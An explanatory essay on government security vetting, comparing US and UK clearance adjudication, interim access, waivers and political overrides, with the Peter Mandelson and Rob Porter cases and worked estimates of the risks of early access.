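# Interim Clearances and Political Overrides of Security Vetting

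## How security vetting works and where it can be cut short

Security vetting is how a government decides whether to trust a person with its secrets. It has two stages. In the investigation, officials gather facts about the applicant from forms, records, interviews and sometimes a polygraph. In the adjudication, a career official called an adjudicator judges from those facts whether the person should have access. A favourable judgement normally leads to a security clearance, which is an official decision to trust the person with classified information up to a stated level.

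The British check for top secret work can take more than six months, according to *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Few leaders want to wait that long for an ambassador or a close adviser, so governments have kept ways to shorten the process. An interim clearance lets a person start work before the investigation ends. An override lets a senior official or political leader grant access that the adjudicators advised against. Both caused public controversy in the White House from 2017 to 2019 and again in 2025, and in Britain over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, who became ambassador to Washington in early 2025. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice when deciding whether to give a system authority before its testing is complete.

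### One applicant in the American system

Suppose the US Treasury wants to hire an economist, Helen Doyle, to analyse sanctions. The job requires access to Top Secret material and to Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. Doyle cannot apply for a clearance herself. The Treasury, as her sponsor, has to confirm that the job requires access and request the investigation. She then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime.

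Investigators check the form against credit, court and employment records, and against interviews with Doyle and people who know her. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists separate directives governing the use of polygraphs and public social media posts. Investigators collect derogatory information, meaning findings that count against granting access, as well as information in the applicant's favour, but they do not decide the case.

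An adjudicator makes the decision using a published standard, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. According to the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence signed it on 10 December 2016. It took effect the following June. The same test applies to civil servants, military personnel and contractors. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

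Each guideline lists a concern, the facts that may disqualify an applicant, and the facts that may lessen the concern. Suppose Doyle's brother-in-law works for a foreign state bank. Under the foreign influence guideline, this counts against her if her contact with him creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. It counts for much less if his country and position make it unlikely that she would have to choose between his interests and those of the United States. Suppose she also has a shoplifting conviction from age nineteen. The adjudicator asks how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, how old she was, why she did it, whether she has changed, whether anyone could use it to coerce her, and whether she is likely to do it again.

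Under SEAD 4's "whole-person concept," the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information, good and bad, and reaches a common-sense judgement. One serious matter can be enough for a refusal, and so can a recent pattern of smaller ones. Deliberate falsehood is a significant concern in itself because the process depends on applicants giving relevant information about themselves. The directive requires that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." Adjudicators have no discretion over a few matters. For example, a 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment bars agencies from clearing a current unlawful user of controlled drugs, and the directive permits no exception.

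Doyle's adjudicator can approve her, approve her with a warning about future conduct, or recommend refusal. For a concern that would otherwise justify refusal, the adjudicator may instead recommend access with a mitigation, a condition meant to reduce an identified risk, such as extra monitoring or a bar on certain subjects. If she is refused, Doyle can use the review procedure in a 1995 executive order, but SEAD 4 itself gives her no right to go to court. If new derogatory information comes to light after she is approved, the adjudicator considers whether she reported it herself and answered questions truthfully, and whether to suspend her access in the meantime. The agency can later revoke her access.

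### Why the hiring office stands apart

The sanctions unit that wants Doyle neither investigates her nor decides whether to clear her, mainly because it has an incentive to approve her. Her prospective manager deals with the vacancy every day and has seen her talents at first hand, while the damage from a leak might surface years later and fall on another agency's sources. The manager would therefore find it hard to resolve every doubt against her. The separation also protects confidentiality, since applicants and their referees talk to vetting staff about debts, affairs and drug use, and would probably say less if the future boss were going to read it.

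British officials defend the same separation. Catherine Little, the permanent secretary (the most senior official) of the Cabinet Office, oversees UK Security Vetting (UKSV), which carries out the vetting. She told MPs in April 2026 that she had nothing to do with UKSV's day-to-day operations, both to safeguard the information and to prevent undue interference (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). Until that year she had never seen one of its decision forms, and she agreed that most senior civil servants never do.

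Adjudicators are rarely fully separate from the hiring office. In some American agencies, the two are branches of the same organisation. The adjudicators have their own superiors and can cite a published standard, which protects them from an impatient manager, but less well from the head of the agency, who oversees both branches.

### Who has the final say

In the United States, the authority to grant access comes from the president. The Supreme Court traced it to the president's constitutional powers in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), and executive orders delegate it to the Director of National Intelligence and the agencies. An agency's finding therefore binds Doyle and her manager but not the president. SEAD 4 reflects this by excluding from its coverage the president and vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and, unless the president directs otherwise, the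 president's White House staff. Vetting for those staff depends on presidential direction, which a president can change.

Britain also exempts its elected leaders from national security vetting, so ministers see highly classified papers without it, as the Institute for Government explains. UKSV vets almost everyone else. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) put its caseload at an average of 164,700 a year for the two most common lower levels of check. Developed vetting (DV), the check for regular access to top secret material, goes much further, with a full review of the applicant's finances, a long interview about matters such as relationships and drug use, and interviews with referees. Britain has no set criteria for passing or failing. The assessor weighs favourable and unfavourable information against the needs of the role, much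 as an American adjudicator does. An applicant who fails can seek an internal review and then go to an appeals panel.

At the end of vetting, the officer fills in a form, ticking one of three levels of concern (low, moderate or high) and one of three outcomes (clearance approved, approved with risk management, or denied). The UK Government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank extract of the form. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the Commons in April 2026 that UKSV's decision is binding for many departments, but that Foreign Office officials made the final decision on their own staff (parliamentary record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Little called the Foreign Office and the few others like it "make recommendation" departments, a group that does not include the Ministry of Defence, which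 vets a great many people.

The difference arose for administrative reasons. Little told the Foreign Affairs Committee that vetting developed inside the Ministry of Defence after the war, and that from 2017 the government centralised it and moved it to the Cabinet Office. Nearly every Foreign Office post requires DV, so the department kept the final decision as a practical way to handle the volume. An official note of a meeting in April 2026, in the same UK Government publication as the form, records that the prime minister had not known that a department could grant clearance against UKSV's advice.

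Ministers' descriptions can further obscure the difference between binding and advisory cases. Asked when officials may override UKSV, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the employing department "ultimately owns the risk of any appointment decision" (Parallel Parliament, *Senior Civil Servants*, 2026). He did not distinguish between the two kinds of case on this point. His answer is compatible with some UKSV findings being binding if owning the risk means deciding whom to appoint and managing them afterwards, since a department bound by a finding still has to do both. But someone who read only that sentence could easily conclude that every department was free to disregard UKSV.

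The government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule UKSV on 17 April 2026, then extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford completes a review of the vetting system, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. His report was still unpublished on 26 November, when the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee complained that its absence was holding up reform (*Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026).

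### Before the finding, without a check, against the finding

Officials can depart from the normal order in three ways, and each has a different relation to the adjudicator's finding.

An agency grants interim access on preliminary checks, before the full investigation is complete and a finding has been made. For example, an embassy might need a translator by Monday. If a search of police and credit records turned up nothing, the security office could give him an interim clearance while investigators spent the next four months talking to his former employers. He would be reading secret cables throughout, although no one had yet judged his full record. Brookings' *Security clearances at the White House*, a commentary on the first Trump administration, stresses that an interim clearance works just like a permanent one, so a person with interim TS/SCI sees TS/SCI material. If the finding later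 went against the translator, the embassy could end his access, but he would already have read the cables.

A waiver allows an official to drop or postpone a step that the rules normally require, so the case continues with less evidence. For example, an engineer may once have worked for a relief charity in a city now under siege. The rules require an interview with that employer, but the security office waives it and the adjudicator clears her on the rest of the evidence. She has a favourable finding, but nobody has examined her time at the charity.

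An override is a decision that goes against the vetting finding. After a full investigation, an adjudicator might recommend refusing access to an applicant who hid a loan from a foreign businessman. The head of the department could read that recommendation and still grant access, on condition that the applicant sees nothing about the businessman's country. A leader can also refuse access to someone the adjudicators found trustworthy. An override doesn't necessarily break any rule. Where the finding is only advice, the rules allow officials to depart from it, and Little told MPs that, for this reason, due process had been followed in Mandelson's case.

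The official vocabulary can be confusing. In SEAD 4, a "waiver" is a grant of access despite serious derogatory information, which approving officials may make only when the benefit clearly outweighs the security concerns. This resembles an override, but it isn't one if the adjudicator recommended the grant. The directive uses "deviation" for a significant gap in the investigation, although a waiver in the ordinary sense would leave such a gap. British usage is also inconsistent. Little described Mandelson's early access to documents as both an interim clearance and an exception, while a Foreign Office letter, as summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026), called it an "exemption."

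The three cases are also hard to tell apart from the outside, because in each one someone is reading secrets without having passed the whole of the normal process. One person can go through more than one of them. Mandelson saw classified material before his vetting ended, then received clearance against UKSV's recommendation. An interim clearance can itself involve a waiver, if officials skip one of the preliminary checks that early access is supposed to depend on.

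Anyone judging a case needs to know which departure took place, because the officials responsible knew different things. Whoever let the translator start early had no adverse finding to ignore, so it matters whether the preliminary checks were adequate for what he was going to read and how soon the full investigation was finished. In the engineer's case, it matters whether the missing interview could plausibly have changed the result. The department head who cleared the man with the hidden loan had a specific warning and should have to justify overriding it. If that man later betrays a secret, the department head deserves more blame than the embassy would if the translator did. But knowing about the loan also allowed the department head to keep the man away from the files where it mattered most. The embassy could not set such a condition for a risk that investigators had not yet found.

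## Deciding whether to grant interim access

An embassy that lets its translator start before vetting is finished accepts an unknown risk. Three American texts set the conditions for doing so. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which also gives Doyle her right to a review, permits early access in section 3.3. *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as SEAD 8, sets policy on early access for the whole executive branch. A federal regulation, 32 CFR 117, covers the employees of private contractors. All three use "temporary eligibility" for what most people still call an interim clearance.

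### The conditions in the rules

Section 3.3 of the order allows early access in "exceptional circumstances where official functions must be performed" before vetting is complete. The agency must justify the access and speed up the investigation. It must also tell the employee in writing that continued access depends on a favourable result. If the result is unfavourable, access ends at once, along with any assignment that requires it.

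Section 3.3 also limits early access to particular, identified categories of information that the job requires. The embassy could let its translator read the political cables but not the defence attaché's files. On paper, an interim clearance is therefore narrower than a final one, although Brookings found that it works the same way in practice. An agency that defines the category as everything at Top Secret that the post might involve satisfies the wording but gives up most of the protection.

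Only security staff whom the agency head has authorised to judge eligibility may grant early access. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rules can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal. But section 3.3 preserves any power a statute gives the agency head to waive requirements. Some agencies have also let officials affected by a vacancy make the decision. An older Department of the Navy policy, *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)*, allowed a commanding officer to grant interim access to limit disruption to operations. A commander who is short of an analyst has the same incentive as Doyle's prospective manager.

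Under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the government agency responsible for a contractor's security, not the contractor, decides whether to grant access to the contractor's staff. The company's security officer may use the applicant's SF-86 only to check that it is complete. The company can submit a request before the applicant's first day if she has accepted a written offer, but it may not build up a reserve of cleared employees for possible future work.

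Under the contractor rule, the agency may grant early access only if there is no evidence of adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question. The executive order focuses instead on whether the work can wait. An urgently needed translator with a questionable loan might therefore meet the order's test but fail the contractor rule's, while an engineer with a clean record whose work can wait might do the reverse.

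Section 3.3 of the executive order sets no fixed time limit on interim access. *What You Should Know About Interim Security Clearances*, a guide on Military.com, cites the order for a limit of 180 days, with a possible extension of another 180. The order's 180-day limit is in section 2.3, which covers people who have already passed a full investigation and briefly need access to a higher level. Contractors' interim clearances last up to a year unless the responsible agency approves longer, and the White House set its own time limits in 2018.

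### What officials check first

The fullest public list of preliminary checks dates from 1997. SEAD 8 rescinded those standards in 2020, although CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, still carried them in February 2026. They still help show how much an agency may know about someone when it grants interim access.

| Access sought | Finished before access begins | Requested but still under way |
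|---|---|---|
| Secret or Confidential | SF-86 completed and favourably reviewed | Expedited check of national agency, local agency and credit records |
| Top Secret or SCI, with an earlier favourable investigation of a lesser kind | SF-86 completed and favourably reviewed | Expedited full background investigation |
| Top Secret or SCI, with no current favourable investigation | SF-86 completed and favourably reviewed, plus favourable review of FBI criminal and investigative records and two government indexes of past investigations | Expedited full background investigation |

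Under the 1997 minimum standard for interim access at the Secret level, an official had to read a form the applicant had filled in, and a records check had to be requested but not completed. Agencies could add their own requirements, and current practice appears to involve more. The Performance Accountability Council is the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) says that early decisions to let people start work rest on partial data, such as clean forms, fingerprints and "high-yield checks", meaning the sources most likely to turn something up.

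These checks reveal what the applicant admits and what some authority has already recorded. They will usually turn up a conviction or a loan default, but they will not turn up a private debt to a foreign businessman, heavy drinking, a concealed relationship or a former employer's doubts. Investigators learn these things mainly by interviewing people and comparing their accounts, which takes months.

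The preliminary checks can also work against candid applicants. Doyle disclosed on her form that she had a shoplifting conviction and that her brother-in-law worked at a foreign state bank. A reviewer who has only the form cannot tell whether she speaks to him daily or has met him twice, so the safe course is to deny her interim access until investigators find out. An applicant who left the same relative off the form would look less risky and might start work immediately. The full investigation may well expose the lie, but by then the applicant will have had months of access.

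### What stays closed to interim holders

Under the eCFR text, a contractor's employee needs a final Secret clearance, not an interim one, to access three kinds of information: Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and materials; communications security (COMSEC) information, such as codes and the equipment that uses them; and NATO information. An employee with an interim Top Secret clearance can access Top Secret material, but can access these three categories only at the Secret and Confidential levels, and only if they already have a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation.

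The regulation is not entirely consistent on this point. A separate passage on communications security (COMSEC) accepts an interim Top Secret clearance for Secret and Confidential COMSEC material without mentioning a final Secret clearance (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A careful security officer would follow the stricter passage.

Under the contractor rule, the authority in charge of the information decides whether interim holders can access SCI and special access programmes, which are projects with extra controls on who may know of them. Oddly, this means a fixed rule can bar an interim holder from NATO papers while an official has the discretion to show her intelligence sources and methods. The categories closed to interim holders do at least protect information whose loss would do widespread damage, since a stolen cipher could expose every message that depends on it.

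Foreign nationals cannot receive interim clearances under the contractor rule. In rare cases a non-citizen with unusual skills can get a limited authorisation, but it never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. The executive order requires that any other agency considering sharing information with someone who holds temporary access be aware that the access is temporary. That agency can then wait for the final decision.

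### Refusal without appeal

Under section 5.2 of the executive order, an applicant who fails the full process can ask for a written explanation and the documents behind it, bring a lawyer, reply in writing, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. These rights do not apply when an agency refuses an interim clearance, because it has not judged that the applicant fails to meet the standard for access.

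*What You Should Know About Interim Security Clearances* confirms that an applicant cannot appeal the refusal, and adds that a refusal is not a reason to withdraw the job offer and does not indicate the final result. Under the contractor rule, if derogatory information emerges after an employee has started work, the agency may withdraw the interim clearance until the process is complete. The employee cannot appeal the withdrawal either, and it does not count as a denial or revocation.

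There is a good argument for this arrangement. An agency should be able to stop access quickly on thin evidence, and an appeal could easily take as long as the full investigation. The applicant loses time but keeps her right to a full hearing later. The delay can still do serious harm. If the applicant is a senior manager whose eligibility the contractor needs for its own clearance, the contractor must remove her from that post or lose any interim clearance it holds. She may lose her job over an allegation that investigators later dismiss.

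### The case for letting people start

The strongest reason for interim access is how long a full clearance takes. In 2018 the government had about 725,000 open investigations, according to Jones's *Interim Security Clearance*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers. A Top Secret case then took 411 days and a Secret case 173. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) records that reformers made the backlog their first task. By early 2021 the times had fallen to 141 and 74 days, and the backlog had dropped below 200,000.

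The improvement did not last. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, had 259,000 cases in hand in the third quarter of 2024 but only 101,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The total rose to 121,000 in the following quarter. In its supplemental metrics, the council gives a higher figure for that quarter, more than 152,000, and attributes the rise partly to a surge in hiring requests and partly to alerts about people who already have clearances.

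Investigations have become much faster. The council reports that, across all cases in the second quarter of 2026, they averaged 82 days for the high-risk positions that include Top Secret work and 57 days for the moderate-risk positions that include Secret work. But applicants also wait for the case to be opened and for an adjudicator to decide it. ClearanceJobs, another recruitment site, published DCSA's 2026 averages for contractors, which were 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. Of the 243 days, the investigation took 97 and the adjudication 126.

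Even those figures may understate past waits. Until this year, officials usually measured only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, which left out the people who waited longest. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) noted that many candidates wait closer to six months or a year. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 per cent, and that much of what the government reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Comparing old and new averages is therefore a poor way to identify a trend.

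These delays leave work undone. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while its head tried to rebuild a reduced workforce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Some applicants give up, and the council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have passed up government work to avoid the vetting.

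About 80 per cent of workers going through vetting now begin before the final decision, according to the supplemental metrics. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 counted more than 144,000 favourable early decisions at thirteen agencies over the year, each saving an estimated 132 days, or about 19 million days in total. The figures show how much agencies value an early start, but they are not a count of interim clearances. They cover decisions to let someone begin work, many of them for posts that involve no secrets. A recent jump in these decisions came largely from a tripling of the lowest-level cases at the Department of Agriculture and a doubling of the highest-level ones at the Department of Homeland Security.

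The case for interim access also weakens as vetting speeds up. Early decisions for high-risk posts took about 24 days in the second quarter of 2026, while the whole process had most recently taken 148 days even for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Interim access therefore let people start about four months sooner. The council's targets are 75 days for the whole process and 45 for most early decisions, so if agencies only just met both, people would start only a month sooner. Other reforms shorten the wait without giving anyone unvetted access. In 2025 automated adjudication of simple cases produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per decision.

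The executive order requires agencies to expedite the investigation of anyone with interim access, but section 3.3 does not require them to expedite the adjudication that follows. Based on the contractor averages, an interim holder could keep reading secrets for four months after investigators had finished gathering the facts about him. The agency can withdraw access at any time, so an official may act sooner if the file contains something alarming, but only if someone reads the file and notices it.

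### What the record shows about mistakes

An interim decision can wrongly admit someone unsuitable or hold back someone suitable. The first mistake gets the publicity. In September 2017 Dan Payne, then director of the Defense Security Service (now DCSA), told a conference that murderers, rapists and paedophiles had obtained access through interim clearances, and that he was withdrawing such clearances every week.

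Payne's statement is strong evidence that preliminary checks can miss grave crimes, but weak evidence of how often they do, because the rate depends on how many people held interim clearances. If the agency withdrew one a week, the annual rate would be about one in a thousand among 50,000 interim holders. Among 5,000 it would be about one in a hundred, which most security officers would find intolerable. The withdrawals can be read as a success, because the full investigation caught people whom the preliminary checks had missed, or as a failure, because those people had already been given access.

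The council's recent supplemental metrics cover how many people start early and how long the early decision takes. They omit the share of requests that agencies decline, the early decisions that agencies later reverse, and the reasons for either. The council would need these missing figures more than the published ones to judge whether interim access is safe. The published figures are also incomplete, because agencies have to collect them by hand and only about half responded in the previous quarter.

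The closest published rate is for people who have already been approved. DCSA's continuous vetting system, which runs automated record checks on them, produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to the late 2025 progress report. An alert may turn out to be minor, and these people have usually passed a full investigation already. Still, the rate suggests that some interim holders will have something in their records worth checking, in addition to any problems the records don't show.

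The second kind of mistake is almost never noticed. If Doyle waits eight months because of her brother-in-law and then receives a final clearance, no one holds an inquiry, even though her unit did less work on sanctions while she waited. An official who fears only the first kind of mistake will therefore refuse too many people, while pressure from an impatient minister will probably lead officials to refuse too few.

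### One thousand applicants: an invented example

Good error rates are lacking, but an example with invented numbers can show how the benefits and risks relate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for posts that require access, and a full investigation would find 980 of them suitable and 20 unsuitable. Preliminary checks stop 12 of the unsuitable applicants and wrongly hold back 98 of the suitable ones. Everyone else receives interim access 160 days before a final decision.

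That puts 882 suitable people to work early, for a total gain of 141,120 days. It also gives 8 unsuitable people a total of 1,280 days of access, or about one day of exposure for every 110 useful days gained.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable and the agency runs no preliminary checks, as a presidential memorandum of January 2025 permitted for some White House staff. All 900 sound applicants start early and provide 144,000 useful days, but all 100 unsuitable ones also start early and create 16,000 days of exposure. The ratio of useful days to days of exposure falls to 9 to 1. Useful work increases by 2 per cent, while exposure rises to more than twelve times its previous level.

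Two things changed in that second case, and it helps to separate them:

| Unsuitable applicants per 1,000 | Preliminary checks | Useful days | Days of exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 141,120 | 1,280 | 110 to 1 |
| 20 | No | 156,800 | 3,200 | 49 to 1 |
| 100 | Yes | 129,600 | 6,400 | 20 to 1 |
| 100 | No | 144,000 | 16,000 | 9 to 1 |

In these figures, the quality of the applicants matters more than the checks. An agency that recruits people with long careers in public service may fit the first row. One that hurriedly hires campaign staff and business associates has less reason to assume it does, and would need the checks more while facing more pressure to skip them.

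The general formula is short. Let *u* be the share of applicants who are unsuitable, *s* the share of those whom the checks stop, and *h* the share of sound applicants whom the checks wrongly hold. The ratio of useful days to days of exposure is then

(1 − *u*)(1 − *h*) ÷ *u*(1 − *s*).

In the first case this ratio is 0.98 × 0.9 divided by 0.02 × 0.4, or 110.25. The length of the wait does not affect the ratio, because a longer wait increases the benefit and the exposure in the same proportion. A backlog is therefore a reason to grant more interim access only because more work is at stake, and it does not improve the odds on any one applicant.

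The example also helps judge whether the checks are worth having. If the agency with 20 unsuitable applicants dropped the checks, it would gain 15,680 useful days and add 1,920 days of exposure, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The checks are therefore worthwhile if a day of access by an unsuitable person does, on average, more than eight times as much harm as a day of useful work does good. That might not be true for a clerk handling routine Confidential papers, but it very probably is for someone who reads intelligence reports.

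### Why the average can mislead

A ratio of 110 to 1 is not decisive, because it counts every day of exposure equally, whether the person with access is an agent of a foreign intelligence service or a man who forgot to declare a credit card. Exposure usually does no harm. Most people who fail vetting over debts or drinking would never have betrayed a secret, but a very few people could do enormous damage.

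If each useful day is worth one unit, the scheme in the first case gains 141,120 units per thousand applicants. Suppose the worst outcome, in which an interim holder copies an archive that exposes a whole network of sources, would do 10 million units of harm. The scheme would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of that outcome were above about 1.4 per cent for every thousand applicants.

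An agency would be slow to recognise the loss from experience. If the true chance of a disaster were 2 per cent for every 1,000 people, the agency could process 20,000 people and still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no disaster. Its officials would sincerely report that interim access had always worked, though they had only been lucky, and every quiet year would make the preliminary checks look more like a formality.

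A careless employee may be twice as likely to mislay a document in 160 days as in 80, but a spy can copy what he came for in the first week. Faster investigations therefore reduce the danger from careless employees much more than the danger from spies.

The calculation is also less reliable for deliberate infiltrators, because its error rates come from ordinary applicants. The checks in the example stop 60 per cent of unsuitable applicants, who have convictions and bad debts because they didn't live with vetting in mind. A foreign intelligence service can choose people with clean records and coach them through the SF-86, and the checks may stop almost none of them. The service can also learn which posts come with interim access and have its candidates apply for those, so they may exploit a weakness that hardly matters among a thousand ordinary applicants.

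A well-prepared spy might also pass the full investigation, in which case interim access only let him start earlier. Only the harm that a completed investigation would have prevented should count against the interim clearance, which lowers the estimated harm, perhaps by a great deal. But interviews with neighbours and former colleagues are harder to prepare for than a database search, so some infiltrators would fail at the stage that interim access postpones.

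An agency can reduce the worst-case harm more by limiting what a person sees than by refining its judgment of him. The average risk is probably a reasonable guide for the embassy's translator, who handles visa correspondence, because even a dishonest translator could take little of value. It would be a poor guide for an adviser who asked to read the names of agents on his first day.

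## Limiting interim access and bringing it to an end

Executive Order 12968 sets no time limit on interim access, so the holder keeps it until someone finishes the case. Dozens of White House aides kept interim access this way in 2017. One continued to read the president's papers for eleven months after the FBI first sent in derogatory information about him.

### Rob Porter's year of interim access

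Rob Porter became White House staff secretary in January 2017. The staff secretary controls the documents that reach the president, many of them classified, and Porter handled them on an interim TS/SCI clearance. Two former wives told the FBI, which investigates senior White House staff, that he had abused them, but he denies it.

FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate Intelligence Committee about the bureau's reports on 13 February 2018, but gave only the month of each, in testimony covered by Roll Call's *FBI, White House Offer Different Timelines on Porter Clearance* (2018). An FBI letter from that April gave the exact dates, and is quoted in House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases New FBI Letter Confirming White House Was Informed About Allegations* (2018).

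| Date | Event | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2017 | FBI sends a partial report containing derogatory information | Don McGahn, the White House counsel |
| 21 July 2017 | FBI sends a completed background investigation | White House personnel security office |
| 17 August 2017 | Security office asks for more, including new interviews with Porter, his former wives and his girlfriend | FBI |
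| 1 November 2017 | FBI sends a further report with additional derogatory information | Security office |
| 3 January 2018 | FBI closes its file | None |
| 7 February 2018 | FBI passes on information received after closing the file | Security office |

(The letter dates the closure to January 2017, evidently a slip, since Wray placed it after the November report.)

Porter resigned on 7 February 2018, after the press published the allegations. Five days later the press secretary, Sarah Sanders, said that the White House had learned "the extent of the situation" only on the evening before he resigned. She added that it had received no "specific papers" on the completion of the background check (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Sarah Sanders*, 2018). Wray's testimony the next day contradicted this. Sanders then said that the FBI's reports had gone to the personnel security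 office, which had not yet made a recommendation (CBS News, *White House still fielding questions on Rob Porter*).

The revised account fits the July and November reports but not the March one, which the FBI addressed to McGahn. A White House official suggested that McGahn had not read it, according to iNFOnews. Other officials told the Associated Press that he had heard at least some of the accusations at least four times, starting in January 2017 (Lemire, 2018, *Kelly overhauls White House security clearance process after abuse allegations*). Former officials from both sides of such investigations told the Washington Post they doubted that the security office would have kept the matter to itself. They said that in earlier administrations it would probably have told the counsel's office about anything that put a clearance at risk (Anchorage Daily News, 2018, *Kelly makes changes to White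 House security clearance process after abuse allegations*).

Porter kept his access for 341 days after the first derogatory report, though no one seems to have decided that he should. The security office's request for more interviews was a reasonable response to allegations that Porter disputed, but he went on reading classified papers while the FBI carried out the interviews and while the November report awaited adjudication. American adjudicators normally resolve doubts against the applicant, but only when they reach a judgement. If an interim clearance has no end date, the holder keeps access until then, whatever the doubts.

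In the autumn of 2017, McGahn told John Kelly, the chief of staff, that the investigation had raised a concern involving Porter's former wives. Porter nonetheless took on a more central role, and two officials said he was being considered for deputy chief of staff, according to Sentinel Colorado. Each month of good work gave his superiors another reason to keep him and made it more awkward to refuse him a clearance.

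### The interim holders of 2017

More than 100 people in the Executive Office of the President held interim clearances in November 2017, and at least two dozen of them had started on inauguration day, according to records described by CNN (2018). Porter and two senior advisers, Ivanka Trump and her husband Jared Kushner, had interim access at the TS/SCI level. McGahn and Sanders had final Top Secret clearances but only interim access to SCI. Roll Call's *Kelly Admits Missteps With White House Aides' Clearances* (2018) reported a higher figure of over 130 appointees without full clearance. Neither figure separates difficult cases from those that were only waiting to be processed.

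Security staff had noticed the problem early. Tricia Newbold, a career official who managed adjudications in the personnel security office, told congressional staff in 2019 that "we were getting out of control with the interim clearances." She said another agency had asked her office in early May 2017 to reduce the number of interim SCI clearances. Several people with high-level interim clearances were later refused permanent ones, including two senior officials whose files raised concerns about personal conduct and foreign influence. Newbold knew of no review of what they had read in the meantime (House Oversight Committee's *Summary of Interview with White House Whistleblower on Security Clearances* (2019)). She was in dispute with her managers over several issues, including 25 refusals that superiors had overturned, and the committee's majority staff wrote the summary. But the late refusals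 are on record inside the White House, which never published figures to rebut her.

On 7 November 2017, the White House security office told officials at the Office of Management and Budget by email that it would issue no new interim clearances and would reject pending requests, but that existing holders could keep theirs (Washington Examiner's *White House prohibited new interim security clearances last year*). The email gave no reason, according to Talking Points Memo's *White House Banned New Interim Security Clearances In November*. Kelly later said he had ordered a halt in September, with exceptions only if he approved them.

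The halt kept new people from reading secrets before their investigations were done. It did not affect Porter, on whom the FBI had sent its third report six days before the email, or the two dozen people who had been waiting since January. Sparing existing holders is easier for a manager because nobody loses access and no work stops, but they probably posed a greater risk than the new people did.

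### Why an old interim clearance is riskier than a new one

In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, 882 suitable people and 8 unsuitable ones received interim access, so 0.9 per cent of the holders were unsuitable at the start. The example assumed that every case took 160 days. In practice, simple cases finish first, while a case with an unexplained loan or a disputed allegation stays open as investigators seek more information.

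If officials settle 90 per cent of the suitable people's cases by day 180 and none of the unsuitable people's, about 88 suitable people remain on interim clearances alongside all 8 unsuitable ones. The unsuitable people now make up 8.3 per cent of holders. Their share has risen about ninefold because the easy cases were settled first, even though nobody has become less trustworthy.

The size of this effect depends on whether unsuitable people's cases really do take longer:

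| Sound cases settled by day 180 | Unsuitable cases settled by day 180 | Sound holders left | Unsuitable holders left | Unsuitable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 882 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 20% | None | 706 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 90% | None | 88 | 8 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 88 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 88 | 0.8 | 0.9% |

The rule behind the table is that the odds of a remaining holder being unsuitable equal the starting odds multiplied by

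(share of unsuitable cases still open) ÷ (share of sound cases still open).

If every unsuitable case is still open but only a tenth of the sound ones are, the multiplier is 10, and odds of 8 to 882 become about 8 to 88. If delay affects both kinds of case equally, the multiplier is 1 and the age of an interim clearance is not evidence either way. As the second row shows, an old case is only slightly more worrying than a new one where vetting is slow for everyone. As vetting gets faster, an overdue case becomes stronger evidence of trouble.

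Keeping the 8.3 per cent group in place for another 90 days would yield 7,920 useful days and 720 days of exposure, a ratio of 11 to 1. The ratio was 110 to 1 when the whole group started. The extension would do more harm than good if a day of exposure does more than 11 times as much harm as a useful day does good.

Brookings instead emphasized how much a long-term interim holder has already learned, which a later refusal cannot erase. This is a good reason to set a limit early but a weaker reason to withdraw access on day 180, because withdrawal cannot erase that knowledge either. The decision on day 180 depends on the risk over the next 90 days, which the change in the group increases.

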